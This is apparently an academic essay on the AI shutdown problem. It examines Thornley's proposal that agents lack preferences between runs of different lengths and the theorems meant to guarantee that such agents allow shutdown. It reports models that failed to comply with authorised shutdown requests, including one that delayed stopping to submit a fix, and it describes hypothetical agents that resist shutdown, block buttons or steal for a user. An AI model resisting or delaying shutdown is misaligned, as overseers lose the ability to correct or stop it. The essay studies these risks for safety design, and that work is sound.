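# Whether guarantees that an AI will allow shutdown require a fact about its preferences

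## The question and the ideas it depends on

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that is good at its work and still lets people turn it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. In the simplest case, such an agent might operate in a small simulated world where it can end its run early or continue to a later end. It would choose each option half the time and, either way, collect as many coins as that run allows.

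The agent's half-and-half record fits several descriptions of its preferences. It may have no preference between short and long, or it may value the two exactly equally, which is a different condition. It may also want its choices to be varied, and care about length only as a means to that. An engineer who has to sign the claim that the agent will allow shutdown needs to know whether she must find out which description is right, or whether it is enough to know what the agent would do when somebody tries to shut it down. There may also be no fact about which description is right.

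### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets three requirements for an agent. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it otherwise pursues goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the press because an agent that wanted to be off might do harm on purpose so that people would press the button. It must be competent because if safe agents were useless, developers would go on building useful but unsafe ones.

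The problem arises only for agents with some power over their own off switch. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, cannot stop anyone from turning it off, so what it wants, if it wants anything, makes no difference to whether it is shut down. Once an agent knows about the switch and can disable it, shutdown depends partly on what the agent wants. In a footnote, Thornley says that readers who dislike talk of machines wanting things can suppose instead that the agent acts as if it wanted them. Whether a shutdown guarantee requires a fact about the agent's preferences depends largely on whether that substitution loses anything.

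The problem comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which requires a "corrigible" agent to do more than allow shutdown. The agent must tolerate or help with all kinds of correction, not deceive its programmers, and repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' control when it builds new agents or modifies itself.

Current models do not always shut down when an authorised operator asks them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on a set of software tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest overall rate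 for a single model in any of these settings was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but delayed stopping, giving as its reason that a finished fix had not been submitted. Biyani and colleagues classify such explanations, but they score only what the models did and do not treat a stated reason as proof of the underlying motive.

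### Why neutrality is a knife edge

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues worked out what happens when the agent maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets whatever utility its task yields. If somebody presses it and the agent shuts down, the agent gets a fixed utility *c*. Their two theorems show that the agent will accept some loss to make a press less likely if *c* is too low, or more likely if *c* is too high.

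Suppose, for example, that the task is worth 10 and the chance of a button press is one half if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can use a trick to cut this chance to one tenth, but it would then do the task slightly worse, so the task would be worth only 9.

- Leaving the button alone has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*.
- Using the trick has expected utility 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*.

The agent gains by using the trick whenever *c* is below 7.75. It gains by using an opposite trick, which raises the chance of a press to nine tenths at the same loss of utility, whenever *c* is above 10.25. Between those values the agent leaves the button alone. This safe range narrows as the loss shrinks, and both ends approach 10, the exact value of the task, as the loss approaches zero. Soares and colleagues accordingly set *c* equal to the most utility available with the button unpressed. That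 is easy to arrange in a model with three timesteps, but when new opportunities keep changing the value of carrying on, a payoff that was once correct may no longer be.

The problem arises even without numerical rewards. Thornley traces it to a property that decision theorists call completeness. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Suppose it is also indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. Since it prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, for each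 short run there can be at most one long run that the agent considers exactly as good. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six pairs and must prefer one length to the other in at least 30.

The proof also assumes that preferences are transitive and that adding a third option does not change how the agent ranks the first two. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that, under some further conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. So a useful agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown only when it happens to value the short and long outcomes exactly equally. Thornley calls this a knife edge and expects engineers to achieve it only rarely.

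Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much the theorems show about real danger. Thorstad points out that an agent that receives a shutdown request learns that carrying on may turn out badly. If it cares at all about what people want, it will not be indifferent between a run in which it defies the request and one in which it obeys, yet one of the theorems' conditions requires roughly that indifference. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. The objection seems fair against anyone who uses the theorems to argue that catastrophe is likely, which is the argument Thorstad targets. It is less useful to an engineer who wants an assurance that holds even if training went wrong, because in that case she cannot assume that the agent cares about requests.

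### POST and two ways of having no preference

Thornley avoids the knife edge by dropping the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. A trajectory is a possible run of the agent from start to shutdown, represented as an alternating sequence of states and actions, with one of each per timestep. Two trajectories are same-length if shutdown comes after the same number of timesteps. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between any pair of different-length ones.

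The agent's preferences among runs of the same length matter little for shutdown. Thornley deliberately includes an agent that cares only about paperclips. This agent takes the run with more paperclips when both runs last ten steps, but it sometimes takes either one when the choice is between a ten-step run with three paperclips and a twenty-step run with a thousand. Further premises are needed to show that such an agent allows shutdown, because real agents choose between uncertain prospects and rarely between complete runs.

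"Preference" has a technical sense here. In *The Shutdown Problem*, a longer companion to the journal article of nearly the same name, Thornley lists several things that a preference for X over Y might involve: a disposition to choose X, to feel happier at the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, or to judge X better. He uses only the first, so an agent has a behavioural preference for X over Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. It lacks a preference between them if it would choose stochastically, with some probability of choosing each. Thornley does not claim that this is all preference means in the ordinary sense. He uses the word as shorthand for behaviour because he thinks only behaviour matters for building agents that do not resist shutdown.

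By this definition, the half-and-half agent lacks a preference between its short and long runs, and so would an agent that chose the long run nine times in ten. The definition also gives engineers a behavior to train for. Thornley's method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent can neither observe nor remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is mix short and long runs. Because the method rewards variety, the suspicion that the agent merely wants variety is hard to dismiss without argument.

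Thornley distinguishes two kinds of lack of preference. Indifference is a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening of an option turns into a preference. For example, someone may be indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, but one more bill in either envelope would decide the choice. A preference gap is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options becomes somewhat better or worse. Thornley's example is an ice cream customer who picks at random between pistachio and mint, and still picks at random between pistachio and mint choc chip, but always takes mint choc chip over plain mint. The chips improve the mint for this customer, but not enough to make it preferred to pistachio.

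The customer's choices can't be represented on a single scale of utility, with one number for each flavour. Pistachio would need the same number as both mint and mint choc chip, but mint choc chip would need a higher number than mint. People still make choices like these all the time.

The customer's gap has limits, since in Thornley's example adding raisins to the mint makes the customer choose the pistachio. The gaps that POST requires are unlimited, so no improvement to a long run makes the agent reliably choose it over a short one. Adding a coin to the short run would help test whether the half-and-half agent has such a gap. If one coin is enough to make it choose the short run every time, it was indifferent between the two runs. If it keeps mixing whatever anyone adds to either run, it has the gap that POST requires.

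### Hidden answers and missing answers

That check establishes what the agent prefers in the behavioural sense, but may leave open what it prefers in any fuller sense. A question like that can stay open in two quite different ways.

Suppose an engineer has watched the agent choose ten times, and it chose the short run five times and the long run five times. She wants to know whether its probability of choosing the short run is 0.5 or 0.6. An even split occurs about 25% of the time if the probability is 0.5 and about 20% of the time if it is 0.6, so ten choices barely help her decide between them. But the trained program has a definite probability, which she could find by running a few thousand more trials or looking at the program's output. Her question is underdetermined, meaning that it has an answer but the evidence so far does not reveal it.

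A thermostat could be described as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees, or as wanting the metal strip in its switch to be straight. If someone holds a match to the strip, the heating goes off in a cold room. The thermostat could then be described as being wrong about the room, or as getting what it wanted from the strip. Someone might know every part of the device, and everything it would do in any circumstances, and still have no reason to pick one description over the other. Plausibly, the question of what the thermostat wants is indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles it, so further experiments would not help.

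The idea that behaviour might fit several such descriptions comes from a problem in philosophy called radical interpretation. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" fit every observation she could make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine did not think the translator was missing any information, because he claimed that no fact makes one translation correct. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, moved from translation to interpretation. He argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out speakers' meanings and beliefs together, since she cannot start with detailed knowledge of their beliefs. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked what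 fixes an imagined man's beliefs, desires and the meanings of his words, given every physical fact about him. Lewis called the man Karl and proposed a set of constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and should be roughly those he ought to have given his history. Lewis held that there is indeterminacy wherever the physical facts do not decide what Karl believes, wants or means.

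An ascription describes an agent as having certain preferences and beliefs, in order to explain or predict its behaviour. An ascription is admissible if it fits all the relevant evidence, and if several ascriptions are admissible, the agent's preferences are indeterminate. Quine limited his translator's evidence to observable behaviour, while Lewis allowed all physical facts, including the agent's inner workings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies Lewis's version of the problem to neural networks, where the evidence includes the network's structure, weights, activations and history as well as its inputs and outputs. Two ascriptions that fit an agent's choices equally well might therefore differ in how well they fit its inner workings. So far, the fact that several ascriptions fit the half-and-half record shows only that the record is not enough to choose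 between them.

### Two views of what a guarantee needs

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to have no incentive to resist its creators, even after it modifies itself. They called it unwise to build a system that wants to resist but cannot, and compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Thornley is concerned only with shutdown, and only with how the agent behaves. This difference leads to two views about the engineer's claim.

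The dispositional view is that a shutdown guarantee needs only facts about the agent's shutdown-relevant dispositions, meaning what it would do when its actions can affect whether or when it is shut down. On this view, given those facts, the guarantee is no weaker if we don't know what the agent prefers in any fuller sense, or if there is no fact about what it prefers in that sense.

The underlying-preference view is that a guarantee that an agent will allow shutdown also needs a fact about what the agent prefers if it is to survive reflection and self-modification. An agent that can examine its own choices and rewrite itself may come to act on whatever led to those choices. On this view, the engineer cannot predict how the agent will then behave unless she knows what led to them.

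## Stating the guarantee and finding what each premise is about

The two views disagree about what a shutdown guarantee needs, so a full example is useful. Thornley gives one as a chain of proofs. He starts from POST, adds conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, and concludes that the agent never resists shutdown when resisting would mean giving up something it values. The conditions below come from the July 2026 version of his paper.

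### From complete runs to lotteries

POST covers only choices where each option is certain to lead to a particular trajectory, or complete run. In the wider world, an agent chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to various trajectories. Thornley compares lotteries by their possible trajectory-lengths, meaning the lengths that have a probability above zero.

- Two lotteries are same-length if they make exactly the same lengths possible. One might give a 60% chance of a one-step run and a 40% chance of a two-step run, while the other gives 90% and 10%.
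- They are part-shared-length if they have some possible lengths in common but not all.
- They are different-length if they have none in common.

Thornley's first proof derives a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL) from POST and three further conditions. POSL allows preferences between same-length lotteries and no others. Thornley thinks engineers could also train for POSL directly.

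Negative Dominance deals with different-length lotteries. It requires that if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it also prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. When X and Y have no lengths in common, POST rules out any preference between their trajectories, so the agent has no preference between X and Y.

Part-shared-length lotteries need the other two conditions. Acyclicity requires that the agent's preferences never run in a circle. Non-Arbitrariness is about prospects, which are lotteries that also specify which trajectory the agent gets in each possible state of the world. If the agent has a preference between at least one pair of part-shared-length lotteries, Non-Arbitrariness requires that, for some ε above zero, the agent prefers prospect F to prospect G whenever it prefers F's trajectory in states with a total probability of at least 1 − ε and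 prefers G's trajectory in no state. Such pairs are the best candidates for a preference, so it would be arbitrary to have preferences between other pairs but not these.

Thornley shows that these conditions conflict if the agent has even one preference between part-shared-length lotteries. His example is an agent that prefers more money to less in runs of the same length. The three states below are equally likely. A short run lasts one step and a long run lasts two.

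| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

The agent prefers each prospect to the one below it in two states, and in the remaining state it has no preference because the lengths differ. If ε is above one third, Non-Arbitrariness makes the agent prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to F. By the same reasoning it prefers F to A, which completes a cycle and violates Acyclicity. Tables with more states give the same result for smaller values of ε.

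Thornley argues that resisting and allowing shutdown are same-length lotteries, because a short run and a long run remain possible under both. For example, resisting might leave a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step, and allowing it a 99% chance. Thornley offers this as a reply to the worry that an agent with these preferences will resist shutdown at random, since it picks at random between short and long runs.

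He argues that competent agents always face same-length lotteries. Suppose an agent gave some length a probability of zero after a certain action. If it updated its beliefs by conditioning on its evidence, it could never raise that probability, whatever it learned. It might also accept a bet in which it lost everything if its run had that length and gained nothing otherwise.

This removes the worry about random resistance, but it also means that POSL does not rule out resistance. POSL allows any preference between same-length lotteries, including a strong preference for resisting shutdown over allowing it.

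### From POSL to Neutrality

The condition that rules out such a preference is "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts" (ILPACS). Roughly, an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes prefers not to pay to change their odds. To state it exactly, suppose lottery X gives lotteries X₁ to Xₙ with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and lottery Y gives Y₁ to Yₙ with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. All these probabilities are above zero and below one. ILPACS requires the agent to prefer X to Y if:

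- it lacks a preference between any two of X₁ to Xₙ;
- it prefers each Xᵢ to the corresponding Yᵢ or is indifferent between them; and
- it prefers Xᵢ to Yᵢ in at least one case.

The *q*s can differ from the *p*s in any way, so no improvement in the odds makes up for the cost.

Neutrality applies this to trajectory-lengths. For same-length lotteries X and Y, it requires the agent to choose X reliably if the agent prefers X to Y given at least one possible length and, given each of the others, either prefers X or is indifferent.

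The proof divides X and Y by length, so that X₁ is what X gives at the shortest possible run length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. X₁ and X₂ are different-length lotteries, so by POSL the agent has no preference between them. X and Y meet the other requirements of ILPACS because X is no worse than Y at any length and is better at one. The agent therefore prefers X to Y.

This step uses only the part of POSL about different-length lotteries, and that part follows from POST and Negative Dominance. An engineer can therefore reject Non-Arbitrariness and still derive Neutrality.

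Thornley illustrates the result with his paperclip agent, which knows that people want to shut it down. It can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Option | Chance of a one-step run | Paperclips in that run | Chance of a two-step run | Paperclips in that run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

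An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist, because resisting gives an expected 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. The neutral agent allows shutdown, because Allow gives more paperclips at each length. It gives one rather than none if the run is short, and three rather than two if it is long. Resisting has the higher expected total only because it makes the long run more likely, and a neutral agent never accepts fewer paperclips at each length in exchange for that.

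Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will wish you had kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you should keep it. It fails because refusing to pay makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case in which someone asks for $10 to protect your car, and he accepts that such reasoning can go wrong. It goes wrong there because you prefer paying and having your windshield intact to not paying and finding it smashed. The paperclip agent has no corresponding preference for a two-step run with two paperclips over a one-step run with one.

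That seems to answer the charge that the agent errs by its own standards, but the people it works for may still end up worse off. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent that earns money for a user can work or steal. Working adds $1 and leaves a 99% chance of carrying on to earn another $100. Stealing adds $2 but leaves only a 1% chance of carrying on. Stealing earns more at each length, so a neutral agent steals, although the user's expected gain is then $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts. This reply depends on the shutdown guarantee, so it can't help establish that guarantee.

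### From Neutrality to no resistance

The paperclip example has only two options, and it assumes that resisting has a cost. Two more conditions make the result general.

Maximality covers choices among more than two options. It requires that the agent never choose an option if it prefers another available option, and that it choose stochastically among the options that remain.

Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC) is true in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it, where the two are related in the same way as Resist and Allow. Both options must be same-length lotteries. The agent must prefer allowing shutdown given at least one possible length, and either prefer it or be indifferent given each of the others.

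When ReSIC is true, Neutrality implies that the agent prefers some way of allowing shutdown to each way of resisting it. Maximality then implies that it won't choose any way of resisting. A parallel argument covers agents that try to cause their own shutdown. In an online comment, Thornley says that neutral agents won't deliberately try to get shut down if doing so uses up resources.

ReSIC depends partly on the world and partly on the agent. Thornley thinks it is almost always true, because resisting uses at least a little time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on what it values. But an agent that valued resistance for its own sake would not count resisting as a loss. So ReSIC does restrict the agent's preferences between same-length runs.

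### Neutrality+ and long-term work

Neutrality does not determine what an agent chooses when one option is better at one run length and worse at another. Suppose an agent can add $1 to a user's account immediately or invest to add $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance that shutdown will come before the investment pays off. A useful agent should invest, but Neutrality leaves the choice open because taking the dollar is better if the run is short and investing is better if it is long.

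Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. For each length *i*, let *u*ᵢ be a utility function that represents the agent's preferences among lotteries whose runs all have that length. Neutrality+ says that if X and Y make the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever

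Σ *u*ᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ *u*ᵢ(Yᵢ),

where each sum runs over the possible lengths. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option in question. Neutrality+ omits those probabilities. If utility is simply dollars earned, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip example, Allow scores 4 and Resist scores 2.

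These sums make sense only if utilities at different lengths are on a common scale. Thornley sets the scale using a rule he calls the Ramsey Yardstick. The step from Y to X at one length counts as equal to the step from Y′ to X′ at another if and only if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries. One gives an even chance of X or Y′, and the other an even chance of Y or X′. Engineers can choose the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between a particular pair of such lotteries. To count as indifferent, the agent must choose between the two at random and reliably take whichever one the engineers improve, because random choice alone might reflect a preference gap.

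The derivation of Neutrality+ also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that the agent is indifferent to replacing part of a lottery with something it regards as equally good, provided the odds of each length stay the same. Suppose X has the larger sum but is worse than Y at one length. Thornley constructs a lottery slightly worse than X whose sum is still larger than Y's. He then moves small, equal amounts of utility from one length to another, leaving the agent indifferent each time, until the new lottery is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one. The agent prefers this lottery to Y by Neutrality, and therefore prefers X to Y by transitivity.

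An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down, even though it may know that it can. Its preferences between same-length lotteries are also complete. If deployed agents choose only between same-length lotteries, the preference gaps that POST requires will never show up directly in deployment and will matter only through their effect on those choices.

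### When resisting has no cost

Thornley accepts that ReSIC is sometimes false. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent spends no resources on resisting shutdown, so it could not make more paperclips by leaving the button accessible. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

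The agent might also create other agents to help with its work, and those agents might resist shutdown. In another comment, Thornley says that POST by itself does not rule this out. He expects that the easiest helpers to make would be exact copies, which would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing.

The case is harder when the length of a run is evidence about something else. Suppose that if the paperclip agent resists and is still running at the second step, it takes this as a sign of its own power and expects to make ten paperclips instead of two. Resisting is now worse than allowing shutdown if the run is short (zero paperclips against one) but better if the run is long (ten against three).

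Thornley says that Neutrality leaves this choice open. If utility is the number of paperclips, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ resists, because ten is more than four. The condition that makes the agent useful therefore makes it reliably resist in a case where Neutrality alone only permits resistance.

Thornley's strongest reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. In his numerical example, the agent expects eleven paperclips if it survives a feeble attempt, so it prefers to make a feeble attempt. That raises its chance of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects such effects to weaken as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will treat it. These are reasons to think this kind of resistance would rarely succeed, but they do not show that it won't occur.

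Neutrality does not rule out resisting when resistance has no downside for the agent and gives it the same results at each length. Developers can make such cases rarer by giving resistance a downside. Thornley suggests training the agent to be averse to resisting, since even a weak aversion would count as a downside, or pledging to stop trading with agents that resist.

### The premises as claims about choices

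Thornley defines preference as reliable choice, so we should be able to replace every mention of preference in the proof with a claim about what the agent would choose. The table does this for the conditions that lead to the shutdown result. It leaves out Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness, which Neutrality does not depend on.

| Condition | As a claim about choices | Why Thornley expects it |
|---|---|---|
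| POST | Between two certain runs of different lengths, the agent would sometimes take each. Between many pairs of the same length, it would reliably take one. | Training |
| Negative Dominance | If the agent would reliably take lottery X over Y, it would reliably take some possible run of X over some possible run of Y. | Competence |
| ILPACS | If the agent would choose at random among several outcomes, it would reliably refuse to pay to change their odds. | Competence and training |
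| Maximality | From a longer menu, the agent would never take an option that it would reliably reject in favour of another on the menu. It would sometimes take each of the rest. | Extension of the definition of preference |
| ReSIC | For each way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent would reliably take at one possible length or more, and that its choices would rank no lower at the others. | Resisting uses resources |

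The argument works just as well in these terms. Given a choice between one paperclip in a run certain to last one step and three paperclips in a run certain to last two, the agent would sometimes choose each. It would reliably choose one paperclip over none in a one-step run, and three over two in a two-step run. According to ILPACS, an agent disposed to choose in these ways would reliably choose Allow over Resist. The proof doesn't depend on why the agent makes these choices, as the dispositional view requires.

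Beliefs remain after the rewriting. The lotteries an agent faces depend on how likely it thinks each outcome is, so an engineer who predicts its choices must also know something about its probabilities. Thornley connects an agent's probabilities to the bets it would accept, which suggests that they too could be described in terms of choices. It is less clear that choices would determine beliefs and preferences separately.

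POST is also odd when applied to a deployed agent. Thornley says that such an agent never chooses between runs whose lengths are certain and different, because competence requires it to treat every length as possible. POST therefore describes what the agent would do if it had beliefs that no competent agent has. That claim may still be true, and an engineer can still observe stochastic choices between lengths in training, but she can't check the claim by watching the deployed agent.

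ILPACS links training to deployment. The argument uses it to predict, from an agent's disposition to choose at random between certain runs, whether the agent will give something up to delay shutdown. Without ILPACS, the argument doesn't rule out an agent that chooses at random between those runs but resists shutdown in deployment. In the comment about agents seeking shutdown, Thornley says there are "theoretical reasons" to expect agents that satisfy POST to be neutral between lotteries. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses similarly cautious wording, describing Neutrality as "theorized" to keep agents from resisting shutdown. The strength of the theory depends heavily on the case for ILPACS.

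### Two defences of ILPACS

Thornley's first defence appeals to what it makes sense for an agent to do. An ice cream shop offers you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. You have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. The seller offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice if you pay a dollar, and you refuse.

Thornley adds a version in which you can choose your flavour on Mondays but must use the wheel on Tuesdays. It would be strange to spin the wheel on Monday and pay the seller on Tuesday, because paying makes sense only if you like some flavours more than others, and in that case you would have reason to choose one yourself on Monday.

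These questions are persuasive because they treat your willingness to spin the wheel as a sign that you don't mind which flavour you get, which would explain why you keep your dollar. But under the behavioural definition, lacking a preference just means choosing stochastically, and people can do that for other reasons. A parent with one sweet and two children might toss a coin to decide who gets it, because that is fair. If the only coin were badly biased, the parent might pay a little for a fair one. This parent violates ILPACS by choosing at random between the two outcomes and paying to change their odds, but does not seem incompetent.

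Some of Thornley's other language is similar. He notes that neutral agents can have accurate beliefs about their power to affect when shutdown comes, and says that POST "makes them not care" about the probabilities. If POST is only a pattern of choices between certain runs, it can't make an agent do anything. Something that training built into the agent might produce both that pattern and the agent's refusal to give anything up for a longer run. The behavioural definition doesn't support the further claim that this cause is a lack of concern about length.

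The second defence avoids this difficulty because it is about what training rewards. Thornley's example is an agent that fetches coffee. Many reinforcement-learning agents start out choosing between actions at random. If two cups are identical, the user is happy with either, so there is no need to train the agent to stop choosing randomly between them.

Suppose the barista will hand over one of the cups at random, and the agent pays a bribe to make the right-hand cup more likely. It has spent the user's money on something the user doesn't care about, so training will discourage the bribe. Thornley generalises from this case. If a trained agent still chooses at random between two outcomes, the user probably has no preference between them. The user would then probably dislike paying to change the odds of each outcome, so training would probably stop the agent from paying.

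This argument relies on the user's preferences but needs no fact about what the agent cares about. It applies less well to trajectory-lengths than to cups of coffee. The agent chooses randomly between cups because nobody had a reason to train it to do otherwise, but developers trained it to choose randomly between lengths, and the user may well care about length. A user who wanted as many paperclips as possible would want the agent in the paperclip example to resist shutdown. Training on the expected number of paperclips would reward resisting, since the expected number is 1.8 if the agent resists and 1.2 if it doesn't.

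The reward that makes the agent choose at random could even encourage it to give up some reward to change the odds of a short run. In a simplified version of the reward from *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025), the agent completes a series of two runs. Each run is worth 1, except that the second is worth only 0.9 if it has the same length as the first. Suppose that each run has a 90% chance of being short unless the agent intervenes.

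- If the agent leaves the odds alone, the two runs have the same length 82% of the time, and the expected reward is 1 + 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.9 = 1.918.
- If it makes the two lengths equally likely, the runs have the same length half the time, and the expected reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.95.

The agent would gain by giving up as much as 1.6% of its reward in each run to even out the odds. Developers who applied the reward to lotteries in this way would be training the agent to violate ILPACS.

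They could avoid this by separately rewarding the agent for refusing to sacrifice performance to resist shutdown. For example, in choices between same-length lotteries, they could score each run against the best possible result for a run of that length. In the paperclip example, Allow would score 1 in both short and long runs, while Resist would score 0 in a short run and two thirds in a long one. Training on many such cases would favour Allow whatever the odds. No premise in this argument depends on why the agent chooses at random between certain runs.

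But this changes the role of ILPACS, because the developers would be training for Neutrality directly, in the kind of choice that deployed agents face, instead of inferring it from POST. The evidence would also be strongest for cases like those in training. ILPACS covers every lottery and every cost, while Thornley's argument from training establishes only what is likely.

The training defence is therefore enough by itself to support the limited claim that agents trained this way will probably refuse to give anything up for longer runs in situations like those they were trained on. A guarantee must also cover shutdown attempts unlike any in the agent's training. The ice cream defence would help there, because an agent that doesn't mind how long it runs has no reason to give anything up for a longer run in any situation. But to use that defence, the engineer must know that the agent chooses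 at random because it doesn't mind how long it runs.

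## Listing the preferences that fit the same choices

An agent may choose at random between short and long runs because it doesn't mind which it gets, or for other reasons. To see which reasons an engineer can rule out, suppose she has watched an agent choose many times between three runs. Short-1 is a short run with one coin, Long-1 is a long run with one coin, and Long-2 is a long run with two.

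| Choice | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Short-1 or Long-1 | Takes each half the time |
| Short-1 or Long-2 | Takes each half the time |
| Long-1 or Long-2 | Always takes Long-2 |

This is a tidied version of results in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The experimenters trained separate agents in different gridworlds, which are small simulated grids with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one gridworld, the agents chose stochastically between Short-1 and Long-1. In another, they chose stochastically between Short-1 and Long-2, and consistently took Long-2 over Long-1. No agent in those experiments made all three choices, but the experimenters expected that a single agent trained in both gridworlds would.

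### The sweetening test

Economists can mostly infer a person's preferences from her choices if they assume those preferences are complete. Danan explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that, under that assumption, someone who picks *x* when she could have had *y* must like *x* at least as much as *y*. Without it, she might have picked *x* despite being unable to rank the two.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that choices may still reveal whether an agent is indifferent between two options or indecisive, their term for having a preference gap. The test is to sweeten one option, or improve it slightly, and see whether the agent still lacks a preference.

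Long-2 is a sweetened version of Long-1, and the agent prefers it to Long-1. If the agent were indifferent between Short-1 and Long-1, it would also prefer Long-2 to Short-1 and would choose Long-2 over Short-1 every time. It chooses Long-2 only half the time, so it is not indifferent between Short-1 and Long-1.

The same reasoning rules out an agent that values the runs on a single scale and makes random mistakes. In a common model of noisy choice, the probability of taking an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the agent takes Short-1 and Long-1 equally often, they must have the same value, so the agent should choose Long-2 equally often over either one. But it chooses Long-2 over Long-1 every time and over Short-1 only half the time.

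Eliaz and Ok had to weaken a standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, to allow for gaps. When only Short-1 and Long-1 are available, an agent with a gap takes Long-1 half the time. When Long-2 is also available, Maximality implies that the agent sometimes takes Short-1 and sometimes Long-2, but never Long-1. The usual axiom forbids this pattern. If an agent is willing to take either Short-1 or Long-1 from one menu, the axiom requires it to be willing to take Long-1 from any other menu that includes both and from which it is willing to take Short-1.

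*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* states that the test assumes indifference is transitive. That assumption can fail when differences are too small to notice. In a series of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, you might be indifferent between any two neighboring cups but not between the first and the last. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the agent's choices, because the agent reliably detects the extra coin when both runs are long.

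Whether an agent has a gap between two options or is indifferent between them is sometimes a matter of convention. If no sweetening ever reveals a gap, an economist could still say there is one. Eliaz and Ok's "regularity" condition in effect counts such cases as indifference. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this condition doesn't further restrict which patterns of choice the theory can explain. Calling these cases "gaps" or "indifference" doesn't change what anyone should expect the agent to choose.

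### Four ascriptions that pass the test

At least four descriptions of the agent's preferences fit its choices, though plain indifference does not. In each description that fits, the agent prefers more coins to fewer when runs are the same length.

- The agent has a preference gap between short runs and long ones.
- The agent prefers long runs, but training has given it a habit of choosing at random between runs of different lengths.
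- The agent likes variety in how long it runs, and cares about this more than about coins. It mixes short and long runs to get as even a spread as possible.
- The agent has two complete orderings, and draws one of them at random at the start of each episode. In one ordering, every long run is better than every short run. In the other, every short run is better than every long run.

The two orderings are an invented example, included because their predictions differ so much from those of the gap. The liking for variety is related to an idea in economics that people sometimes randomise because they prefer to. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* cites Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* among works arguing that incomplete preferences are common in people. But as that title suggests, someone with no gap may choose at random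 because she likes randomising.

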